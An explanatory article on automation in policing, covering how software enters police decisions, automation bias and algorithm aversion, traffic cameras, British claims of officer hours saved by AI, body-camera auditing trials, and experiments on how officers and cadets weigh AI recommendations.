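# Automation in policing and the human role in AI-assisted law enforcement decisions

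## Police decisions and the ways software enters them

Automation in policing is the use of software to do, or advise on, work that officers, analysts and clerks would otherwise do. Police forces use it to choose areas for patrol, estimate how likely a person is to offend or be harmed, compare faces, raise alerts about wanted vehicles, and draft reports. Most of these tools are decision support, meaning they advise a person who then decides. Forces usually adopt them on the condition that an officer approves an output before it takes effect, an arrangement that engineers and lawyers call a human in the loop. How useful that condition is depends on what officers do with the output.

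### A theft, from report to arrest

In a hypothetical case, a plumber finds one morning that someone has forced the lock of a van and stolen $3,000 worth of tools, and phones the police. It is the fourth such theft in the neighbourhood in a month. The duty sergeant has two cars free that evening and must decide whether they should patrol the streets where the thefts happened or the bars downtown, where fights are more likely. Even at this early stage, software can inform the decision with a map that marks a few blocks as likely places for the next theft.

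A neighbour's doorbell camera has recorded a man in a grey jacket beside the van at 2.10 a.m., with a silver hatchback behind him. A detective has to decide whom to suspect. The old way is to show the picture to colleagues, ring the pawnshops and go through past cases. The detective can also run the picture through a face-recognition search, which returns similar-looking people from a database of booking photographs, or look up the number plates that a roadside camera read that night. Either result may point to a person, but it doesn't establish that this person took the tools.

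Two nights later, a patrol officer sees a man lifting a heavy bag into a silver hatchback three streets away and has to decide whether to stop him. If an alert about the car has just sounded, the officer has to judge the alert as well as the man. The officer stops him and asks about the bag. The man opens it, and the drill inside has the plumber's initials on it. The officer then has to decide whether to arrest him, and afterwards what to write down: the man's exact words, whether he opened the bag freely, and whether the alert came before or after the officer noticed him. Prosecutors and defence lawyers will know the stop largely through that report, and a language model may have written the first draft from the officer's body camera audio.

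These decisions depend on one another. The officer was in that street because of the sergeant's choice and took a second look at the hatchback because of the detective's. A wrong software output early in the case can therefore influence the arrest through the decisions of people who never saw that output.

### Discretion

The officers could lawfully have done something else at each of these points. The patrol officer could have driven on, or could have sent the man home with a warning if the bag had held only one cheap screwdriver. Discretion is this legal freedom to choose whether and how to act in a given case.

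Police have discretion partly because no force has the staff to pursue every offence, and partly because nobody can write a rule for every situation in advance. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) places police officers among the "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who apply general policy to particular people, including judges, teachers and social workers. Lipsky thought these workers faced a conflict with no clean solution. They must treat everyone alike, which calls for rules, but also respond to each person's circumstances, which calls for room to depart from those rules. The policies they apply also tend to have vague and competing goals, so they have to decide on the spot which goal matters more.

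The case against discretion is just as old. Discretion leaves citizens dependent on the judgment and morals of an unelected official, who may be biased or erratic. Much of software's appeal to governments is that it could reduce this dependence. Green cites evidence that algorithms make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do. There is also evidence of high error rates and bias in tools that police forces, courts and welfare agencies have used, and a fixed rule cannot adapt to a case its designers did not foresee. Keeping an officer in the loop is meant to combine the software's consistency with human judgment. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe or recommend such oversight and doubts that people can do what the policies expect.

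### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

Officers have discretion only once a legal minimum is met. In the United States, an officer may briefly stop a person only on reasonable suspicion, which means the officer can state specific facts that would lead a reasonable officer to suspect that person of involvement in a crime. A hunch is not enough. In the theft case, a grey jacket alone would not amount to reasonable suspicion, but the hour, the heavy bag, the silver hatchback and the run of thefts nearby probably would when taken together.

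An arrest requires probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. This standard is higher than suspicion but much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. The initials on the drill provide probable cause. They are also corroboration, meaning evidence of guilt or identity that does not depend on any software's output. The rules differ slightly in England and Wales, where officers generally need reasonable grounds for suspicion both to search someone in the street and to make an arrest, and the arrest must also be necessary.

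American courts have declined to define probable cause as a percentage, so a software risk score of 17 out of 20 does not correspond to a legal threshold. Someone has to judge whether there are other facts and what the score adds to them.

### Levels and stages of automation

Software can be involved in a decision to very different degrees, which are usually distinguished with a ten-level scale from engineering psychology. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it displays all the options, at level 3 a short selection, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ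 only in what people learn afterwards. At level 10 it acts without involving anyone.

The sergeant's patrol map could be at several of these levels. Software that lists ten blocks and leaves the choice open is at level 3, and software that picks one block is at level 4. At level 5, the software sends the route to the patrol car when the sergeant presses "approve". At level 6, it sends the route unless the sergeant objects within five minutes, so silence counts as consent even if the sergeant is on the phone. Level 6 therefore has no human in the loop, in the sense of a person who must approve.

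Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Nothing in the theft case automates acting, so the table's example of that stage comes from traffic enforcement.

| Stage | A police tool | What the tool does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Number-plate reader | Records every plate that passes a camera | Chooses which records to look at |
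| Analysing information | Face-recognition search | Ranks booking photographs by likeness to the doorbell picture | Judges whether any candidate is the man |
| Deciding | Patrol-planning software | Picks blocks for the evening | Accepts the plan or changes it |
| Acting | Speed-camera penalty system | Prints and posts the notice | Hears the driver's challenge, if there is one |

A tool can have a high level of automation in one stage and a low level in the next. A face search does nearly all of the analysis but makes no decision, so a force can truthfully say that a detective decides. However, the detective chooses among the twenty faces on the screen and has no occasion to consider the one ranked four-hundredth. The detective's job also changes from looking for a suspect to checking candidates. Automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it, which Parasuraman and colleagues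 gave as a reason to choose levels of automation with care.

### False positives and false negatives

The software will sometimes be wrong, in one of two ways. In a false positive, it reports something that isn't true, as when a face search ranks an innocent man first or a plate reader misreads a B as an 8 and flags the wrong car. In a false negative, it fails to report something that is true, as when the thief's photograph is in the database but the search doesn't return it.

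Many tools compute a score and report only results above a cut-off. For a given tool, raising the cut-off generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Choosing a cut-off is therefore partly a choice about who bears the mistakes, since false positives harm people who are wrongly stopped and false negatives harm the later victims of offenders the tool missed. Officers are also more likely to learn about false positives, because an innocent person can show, for example, that he was at work that night, while nobody has a reason to look for a name missing from a list.

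### Automation bias

A human in the loop is there to stop such errors from going further. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a detective seeks a warrant for the top candidate in a search even though the candidate's employer has a record of him working that night. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a detective whose search returns nothing does not go on to call the pawnshops.

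The idea of automation bias comes from aviation in the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in airliners. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights that gave them chances to make both errors. They described the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information.

In *Automation*, a study for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka had 80 students do a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported passing points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. In six other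 events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent, and those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These findings make blind faith in machines a less likely explanation for the result. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. A police force could therefore correctly find that a tool improves its average results even though its officers have become worse at catching the tool's failures.

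In Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, and neither did an instruction to verify every directive or the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching students about the two error types cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. Detectives have more time and much more at stake than students at a joystick, but a police force would naturally try adding a second person and a reminder to check.

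The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. One of its main pieces of evidence is an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures presented as an AI's reading of company reports. Participants let more errors through when they had to supply the right figure for each error they flagged. People who were favourable to AI relied too much on the suggestions, while sceptics caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. The participants were online workers reading tables, so the size of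 the effect is weak evidence about police. But the same mechanism could operate in a police station if officers can accept a match with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it.

Over-reliance means following a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants, whatever the reason. Automation bias is only one cause. An officer who doubts an alert but follows it to avoid questions from a supervisor is also over-relying on the system.

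### Distrust of algorithms

People also err by preferring a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm, a habit that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers who had to predict how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who forgives their own bad detour but stops trusting the satnav after it makes the same mistake. In policing, one notorious false alert could similarly lead officers to ignore a tool that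 is right more often than they are.

Not everyone starts out distrusting algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews research that found laypeople give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, a finding called *algorithm appreciation*.

Whether people trust software too much or too little may depend on the kind of question. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a true answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where every method makes mistakes. If this pattern held in policing, people would tend to trust a face match too much and a risk score too little. However, the pattern reflects what researchers chose to study, so it may not hold generally.

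De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that human review can work as intended. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike a patrol officer who may have only an alert about a passing car, they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

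## Which police tasks can be automated, and how completely

Traffic cameras come closer than any other police technology to doing a whole job without an officer. A camera at a junction can detect an offence, identify the vehicle and trigger a fine. In most other police work, software can take over only one stage or chore, such as transcribing a call or blurring faces in a video.

### Traffic cameras

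A red-light camera system uses a sensor to detect vehicles that enter the junction on red. Many systems ignore the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of the red light. The camera photographs the vehicle as it enters and again inside the junction, and the system stores the date, time and speed. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes how software can then read the number plate, retrieve the registered owner's address and driving record, apply the rule for a violation, and print and mail the citation. Speed cameras work in much the same way, except that a speed reading above a set figure triggers the photograph.

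Any human check before the car's owner is notified comes after the software's decision and before the citation is mailed. Hartzog and colleagues call this inspection "cursory". An official looking at two photographs can notice that the software misread a plate, or that the car was pulling aside for an ambulance. The photographs are less useful for detecting a faulty sensor. A system that needs the official's approval for each citation is at level 5 on the ten-level automation scale of Parasuraman and colleagues.

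The law makes speeding enforcement unusually easy to automate. Speeding is a strict-liability offence, so it requires no proof of what the driver knew or intended, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains. The citation also goes to the vehicle's owner, so the system doesn't have to identify the driver. Phone use is harder to detect automatically because the software has to interpret an image of the driver's hands. A dark object beside a driver's ear could be a phone or an electric razor, so the person checking the image has more to decide.

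An error in such a system can affect thousands of people. If a city's cameras issue 200,000 citations a year and 1 percent are wrong, 2,000 people have to pay or contest a fine they don't owe. Hartzog and colleagues point out that making each accusation takes almost no effort with an automated system, while the accused has to spend time answering it. Drivers may also struggle to get evidence about the machine. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* gives the example of breath-testing devices, saying that American courts have found serious flaws in them but that companies and courts often refuse to let defendants see the source code.

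### Turning a speed limit into code

Even a speed limit leaves a programmer much to decide. In an experiment called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, an engineer at the US Military Academy at West Point, and three colleagues asked 52 computer science students to write programs that would find speeding violations and issue mock tickets. The students had two weeks and worked independently. They all received speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute, and a realistic set of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand.

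The groups of programmers received different instructions. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that one group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another group received a written specification, reviewed by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and a spoken briefing to clarify it.

According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the programs issued different numbers of tickets even though the speeds and limits were exact. The same four researchers, Hartzog and colleagues, later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets on a one-hour trip along this kind of route, which had at most two police cars on a given day and often none. Some of the students who had coded the letter of the law noticed that their programs were far stricter than a human officer would be.

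A simplified example shows where such differences come from. Suppose a car's computer records its speed once a second for ten minutes in a 55 mph zone. The car does 58 mph except for three separate one-second drops to 55, so 597 readings are above the limit. Depending on which defensible reading of the law a program follows, it could issue 597 tickets by treating every reading above the limit as an offence, four by counting each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence, or none by allowing 5 mph of leeway.

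A roadside officer hardly has to think about how to enforce a speed limit. The officer takes one reading, usually lets drivers go if they are only 5 or 10 mph over, and writes one ticket. A programmer has to decide in advance how much leeway to allow, how often to measure, and whether speeding for longer is a worse offence. Shay's team concluded that governments shouldn't leave these choices to outside contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to make them.

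The students had little or no legal training and less time than builders of a real system would have, so the experiment probably overstates how much real systems would differ. It is better evidence that programmers have choices to make. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she would accept if she could build in an exemption for herself.

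### How complete enforcement should be

Hartzog and colleagues argued that law enforcement should stay somewhat inefficient. Catching and punishing people has always taken officers' time, so police have pursued only some offences, and legislators have written laws assuming that many violations would go unpunished. Automation cuts the time officers spend on each case to almost nothing. As a result, a law that was tolerable when a driver was caught once every few years becomes much harsher, even though no legislature has voted to change it.

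They propose that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep people, who are slow and unpredictable, at a later one. If cameras detect offences, people should review what the cameras flag. If software also decides who is guilty, a person should review its decisions, and if it issues penalties, a person should hear the appeals. Legal limits, such as the authorisation police need before they tap a phone, can have a similar effect. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, would go further and cap the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period.

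Better accuracy would not answer this objection. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) examines digital searches, such as DNA matching, that can withhold information from police until it is very likely that a particular person committed the crime. Such searches can spare innocent people much intrusion, but the article objects that they detect crime too well. Hartzog and colleagues also argue that breaking the law should remain possible, because civil disobedience of the kind Martin Luther King Jr. practised can change unjust laws. This argument applies more strongly to automated surveillance of protests than to speed cameras.

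Inefficient enforcement also harms people, because it falls on some more than others. An officer who can stop only a few speeding cars has to choose among them, and the choice may reflect prejudice. Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach* describes research on large numbers of body-camera videos that revealed racial differences in how police treat drivers during traffic stops. A speed camera measures every passing car against the same limit, and drivers can be fined without facing an armed officer. Hartzog and colleagues accept that more consistent decisions can reduce biased enforcement. However, the benefit depends on where a city puts its cameras, since people who live near one will get more fines than equally fast drivers elsewhere.

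Much of the disagreement is about whether officials can write leniency into the rules in advance. A leeway of 5 mph is easy to specify, applies to everyone, and would remove much of the absurdity of the 500-ticket commute. An exception for someone rushing a bleeding passenger to hospital is harder, because a speed sensor can't detect the passenger and no list of such exceptions would be complete. This favours detecting simple offences automatically and giving drivers an easy way to appeal to a person. Harry Surden, who moderated the conference session on the experiment, drew a similar lesson from automatic takedowns of online videos, which was that appealing a takedown should be as easy as making one.

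Voters may reject red-light cameras. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to put the cameras on the ballot in 2015, and 59 percent of voters supported a ban.

### Calls, drones and procedural advice

Rick Smith, the chief executive of Axon, which dominates the American market for body cameras, told investors that "probably at least 50%" of a police department's workload could be automated. Aaron Cross, a sergeant who leads the sheriff's deputies' union in Pima County, Arizona, called the claim "absurd" in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* Neither man is neutral, since Smith sells the software and Cross represents deputies whose jobs compete with it for money, so looking at particular tasks is more informative.

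The stakes limit how far police can automate telephone calls. In Britain, people dial 999 in an emergency and 101 to reach the police about anything else. Many 101 calls should go to other organisations. In its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Home Office supports software that transcribes calls and software that helps to sort 101 calls and send them to the right agency, but it does not support using AI to answer 999 calls. Someone can redirect a misrouted complaint about a broken street light the next day, but the harm may be irreparable if software fails to detect that a caller is whispering because an attacker is in the next room. Some people dial 101 about things that turn out to be emergencies, so the sorting system also needs a quick way to hand a caller to a person. The government announcement *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*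 puts the savings from the new system at up to £8.5 million a year.

Some American police departments send drones to incidents as first responders. Rialto, California, agreed to buy such drones in a nine-year, $14.3 million contract that also covers live translation and AI-written reports. A drone can automate the journey and the first look at the scene, but a person still has to take a statement or break up a fight. The police department in Kennewick, Washington, acquired a package of AI features but had not turned them on, because it first had to settle questions such as when it was appropriate to send a drone. Jason Kiel, an assistant chief there, told Proof News that people who call the police are "expecting a police officer to show up".

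Humberside Police, in the north of England, has tested an assistant called Cecil that answers procedural questions from officers in the field. It draws on vetted policies and legislation, and often answers in under seven seconds. BetaNews' *UK police trial AI system to support frontline officers with procedural advice* reports that Cecil scored highly for accuracy and could save the force more than 23,000 officer hours a year. That figure is extrapolated and assumes officers put every procedural question to Cecil. Quick advice is probably most useful to new officers, who are also least likely to notice a wrong answer. By early 2024 more than a third of British officers had served less than five years, up from 14 percent in 2016.

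### The claim of six million hours

A much larger British estimate of saved time covers every force in England and Wales. In January 2026 the National Police Chiefs' Council announced £115 million of government funding for AI, including a national centre called PoliceAI. The council's *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) puts the expected saving at more than six million hours of work a year, equivalent to freeing up 3,000 officers at about 2,000 hours each.

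The chiefs' figure of six million hours is a forecast, and most of the tools it depends on did not exist when they made it. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Neighbourhood Policing* gives it as an estimate for 2028–29. Another, in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, lists the tasks, including analysing CCTV, preparing case files, recording crimes, translating documents, and disclosure (working out what material the defence is entitled to see). It describes the tools as "still being investigated and developed". The government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, schedules pilots in up to ten forces for 2026–27 and a national rollout in 2027. The government expects one million hours a year to come from software that removes private details from audio and video, provided that all 43 forces in England and Wales use it.

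The savings the government has reported so far are much smaller. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, Katz (2026) put the time saved by one transcription tool at 33,000 investigator hours, about half of 1 percent of the six million. The National Police Chiefs' Council's earlier *Better investing in science and technology would free up 15 million hours* bases its estimate of "up to 15 million hours" on a set of local projects that together saved an estimated 347,656 hours a year. Multiplying that by 43 forces gives 14.9 million, so the estimate seems to assume that every force could save as much as all the projects combined.

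Time saved at one step can also be lost at another. Someone has to check a redacted video before it goes to court. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial of AI-drafted police reports, found no significant change in how long the reports took. In the government's showcase example, software went through 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, which contributed to an early guilty plea. Detectives probably wouldn't have watched all 800 hours otherwise, so the software may have improved the investigation while freeing far fewer than 797 hours for patrol.

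Some AI systems need a lot of staff. *Who governs police AI?* (Storer, 2026) cites Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, as saying that a single deployment of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, takes around 15 officers. The government is paying for 40 more of these units. Deploying them all at once would occupy 600 officers, a fifth of the number that the administrative tools are supposed to free, so the whole AI programme would add fewer than 3,000 officers to ordinary duties. This doesn't refute the police chiefs' figure of six million hours, which doesn't cover facial recognition. The officers also make arrests while they are deployed.

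Forces also have little spare money for the change. The National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025) estimates that 77 percent of police funding goes on staff pay. National police computer projects also have a poor record. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that the replacement for the Police National Computer was almost six years late, and its cost to the Home Office had risen by 68 percent by 2021.

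Automation saves the most time when people check its output least. Researchers led by Northumbria University found 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development in the criminal justice system of England and Wales, 27 of them live. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) reports their conclusions that the human in the loop often exists in name only and that people may stop checking a tool once it is nearly perfect. Thorough checking would catch more of the rare errors but take back some of the six million hours saved. The law also limits how far police can reduce checks, because courts need to know where evidence came from. By October 2026, forces had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, over concerns about accuracy and provenance, according to *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026).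 If the pause extends to case files, police will save less time than forecast.

The forecast is more believable as an estimate of how much work software could do than as a promise of 3,000 extra officers. To test it, forces would have to measure total staff time before and after they introduce a tool, including time spent checking and correcting its output.

### Software that audits officers

Software can also review the work of officers. Body cameras record far more than supervisors can watch, and Arnold Ventures' *Evaluating Implementation & Impact of Automated Body-Camera Review on Officers' Professionalism*, a funder's description of one research project, notes that departments review only a slim percentage of their footage. An officer who swears at a driver can therefore be fairly sure that no supervisor will find out unless the driver complains. A program called Truleo analyses the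 language in the recordings, flags incidents for supervisors and tracks each officer's conduct over time. It looks for very good conduct as well as bad, as Michael White of Arizona State University explains in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two randomized trials of whether this kind of auditing changes how officers behave. The researchers ran the trials in two large American agencies and registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. In the Aurora, Colorado, police department, which was under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform), officers showed significantly less substandard professionalism. In the Richland County Sheriff's Department in South Carolina, which had no such outside oversight,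 highly professional interactions were more common. The auditing thus seems to have reduced bad conduct in one agency and encouraged good conduct in the other, but two agencies are too few to establish whether the consent decree explains the difference.

An early summary of the Aurora trial reported a more dramatic 57 percent drop in profanity, insults, threats and similar incidents among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. But *Unprofessionalism Declined When Colo. PD Used AI to Review Bodycams* notes that the summary did not say whether the control group had also changed, so some of the drop could have come from other reforms under way in the department. The later published comparison between randomized groups is better evidence.

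Another trial, in two small Arizona departments with just under 100 officers in total, had less clear results. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers whose recordings went through Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one of the departments. When the researchers pooled both departments, the result depended on whether they corrected for testing many outcomes, since testing more outcomes raises the odds that one will look significant by chance. With so few officers, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

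The professionalism ratings in Arizona came from Truleo itself. Officers might raise their ratings by learning to say "sir" and "thank you" more often without treating people any better. *Artificial intelligence in police research* provides some independent support. It compared an AI program's review of body-camera videos with trained observers' earlier coding of the same videos and found correlations for all five of the program's measures. Even so, the program can be wrong in individual cases. An officer who shouts an obscenity at a man reaching for a knife may be doing the right thing, and a supervisor has to watch the clip to find out.

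The auditing also continues only as long as a department wants it. Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract with Truleo lapse in March, months before the first results came out.

### Tasks that resist automation

Many offences depend on a person's state of mind, which no sensor can measure. Shay's team doubted that programmers could automate laws that involve culpability, and noted that driving fast is not the same as driving recklessly. Theft law is even harder to automate. Suppose two customers walk out of a shop without paying for a jar of coffee, one because she means to steal it and the other because her child has just run towards the road. Security video would show both women leaving with the coffee, so an officer would have to talk to them to tell the two cases apart.

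Sometimes a sensor measures something slightly different from what the law regulates. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records that it stopped, because its wheels were no longer turning. A patrol officer would see the mistake at once. A programmer could add a rule for snow, but would then need others for wet leaves, spilled diesel and other conditions the designers had not anticipated.

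Software also depends on information that someone has to collect in person. A frightened witness may need an hour of reassurance before describing an attacker, and a transcription tool is useful only once the witness starts talking. RUSI warns that cutting officers' paperwork could make this problem worse, since predictive tools learn from the records officers write. If a force saves time by recording less about each incident, its software will have less data to learn from a few years later.

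A task that is easy to automate alone may be risky to automate as part of a chain, where each tool works on the previous tool's output. The Northumbria researchers single out this arrangement because errors can compound. Suppose one program transcribes an interview, a second translates it, a third summarises it and a fourth adds the summary to a case file. If each handles 99 percent of interviews correctly and their errors are independent, about 4 percent of case files will contain a mistake. A detective who reads only the finished file may be unable to tell whether it contains one.

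## How officers weigh a recommendation against their own judgment

An officer usually already has an opinion when software makes a recommendation. The sergeant in the theft case may feel sure that trouble will start outside the bars downtown, while the patrol map marks the streets where thieves have been breaking into vans. If automation bias is the stronger tendency, the sergeant will send the cars to the marked streets, even when there are good reasons not to. If selective adherence is stronger, people follow advice that fits what they already believe and discount advice that does not, so the sergeant would follow the map only if it marked the bars.

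If a force relies on officers to catch software errors, those with strong automation bias would let most errors through. Selective officers, who follow advice when it matches their expectations, would catch the errors that surprised them but miss the others. The errors they miss may be common in software trained on past police records, because officers' decisions shaped those records. Selective officers would also reject correct advice that surprised them, so the force would gain little from the software.

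### An experiment with Dutch officers

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the two ideas on serving police officers. In May 2021, contacts in four Dutch police departments sent an online survey to about 400 officers with experience of street-level work, and 124 gave usable answers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing), which produced 294 responses. In every scenario the suspects had fled, and the officer had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of the two locations.

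The researchers first interviewed officers to learn which location police experience would favour. They then randomly varied both whether the system recommended that location or the other one and whether it gave a reason. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (complete trust) on several questions, such as whether the AI had used the correct information.

In the robbery scenario, two offenders have driven off west in a fast car. Location A is by a motorway entrance and location B is not. In the interviews, officers had said that such robbers almost always escape by motorway, so advice to go to A fits police intuition and advice to go to B contradicts it. Some officers saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a reason for it. The reason for A was that robbery suspects often flee by motorway, and the reason for B was that going there would stop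 the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town. Each officer chose a location and rated the advice.

Average trust across the three scenarios was as follows.

| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted police intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicted police intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |

In the statistical model, officers' trust was 0.377 points higher when the advice matched their own judgment (p = .003, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about three times in 1,000 if the match made no difference). Giving a reason for the advice had no significant effect on trust (p = .328). Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also somewhat more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues concluded that officers are prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that supports what they already believe) rather than automation bias.

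### Lower trust and outright rejection

Officers' trust in contrary AI recommendations averaged 4.73 when no reason was given and 4.98 when one was, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The article therefore overstates its results when it says that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". The officers also may not have found the supposedly contrary recommendations very contrary. They rated how well these matched their professional judgment at about 4.2 out of 7 on average, an estimate based on the overall mean and the gap that the researchers report.

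Selten and colleagues do not report separately how often officers followed advice that fitted police intuition and advice that contradicted it, but their regression implies that officers followed about 58 percent of all recommendations, or roughly 170 of the 294. Only 132 recommendations fitted police intuition, so even if officers followed all of those, they must also have followed nearly 40 of the 162 that contradicted it. The regression also predicts a 57 percent chance that officers follow advice at the average level of trust in contradictory recommendations, and a 59 percent chance at the average level of trust in fitting ones. The difference in trust therefore accounts for very little difference in behaviour, although officers may have rejected contradictory advice for reasons that the trust questions did not cover.

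Officers can also have good reason to put less trust in advice that contradicts their own judgment. Suppose an officer thinks the robbers have a 70 percent chance of passing A and a 30 percent chance of passing B, and knows that the system is right 80 percent of the time. If the system recommends A, the chance that they will pass A rises to about 90 percent. If it recommends B, the chance that they will pass B rises to about 63 percent. A reasonable officer would be less confident in the advice to go to B but should still go there. The Dutch officers couldn't make this calculation, because they had no history with the tool and no figure for its accuracy.

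Also, no one knew which location was correct, so an officer who rejected B might have avoided a mistake or made one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against automation bias, though it is good evidence that officers' existing opinions affect their trust.

Another group of officers chose a location without a recommendation. The researchers left this group out of the analysis because they could not use it to test their hypotheses. Comparing its choices with those of the other officers would measure more directly how often the advice changed an officer's choice.

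### Cadets identifying aircraft

Some experiments have a known right answer, such as face-matching studies, where the researchers know whether two photographs show the same person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports another such experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had ten seconds or less to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

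The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which people could work out the answer from the picture. When the AI gave advice in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it 3.9 percent of the time, and the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. The AI was wrong in only about half of these cases, so the rates when it was wrong were about 8 percent for cadets and about 18 percent for the public.

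Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which they call algorithm aversion. These figures are hard to interpret because they seem to include people who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it. They amount to about nine in ten of the rounds in which the AI was right, but cadets had identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, so in many of these rounds they had probably already given the answer that the AI then recommended. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the system.

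The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about making decisions under pressure, and the researchers suggest that this training helped. But the cadets were also much better at the task, and people who can't recognise the aircraft have more reason to take advice. The public got only 52 percent right in practice, about the same as guessing. The gap in resistance remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. However, AI became far more familiar in the three years between the two surveys, and the public sample came from several countries. Police training may not have the same effect, particularly for tasks where officers get little practice with known answers.

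### Explaining a recommendation

Many designers hope that explanations will help people decide when to rely on AI. Selten and colleagues cite research in which explanations helped people spot a system's mistakes, but also research in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice.

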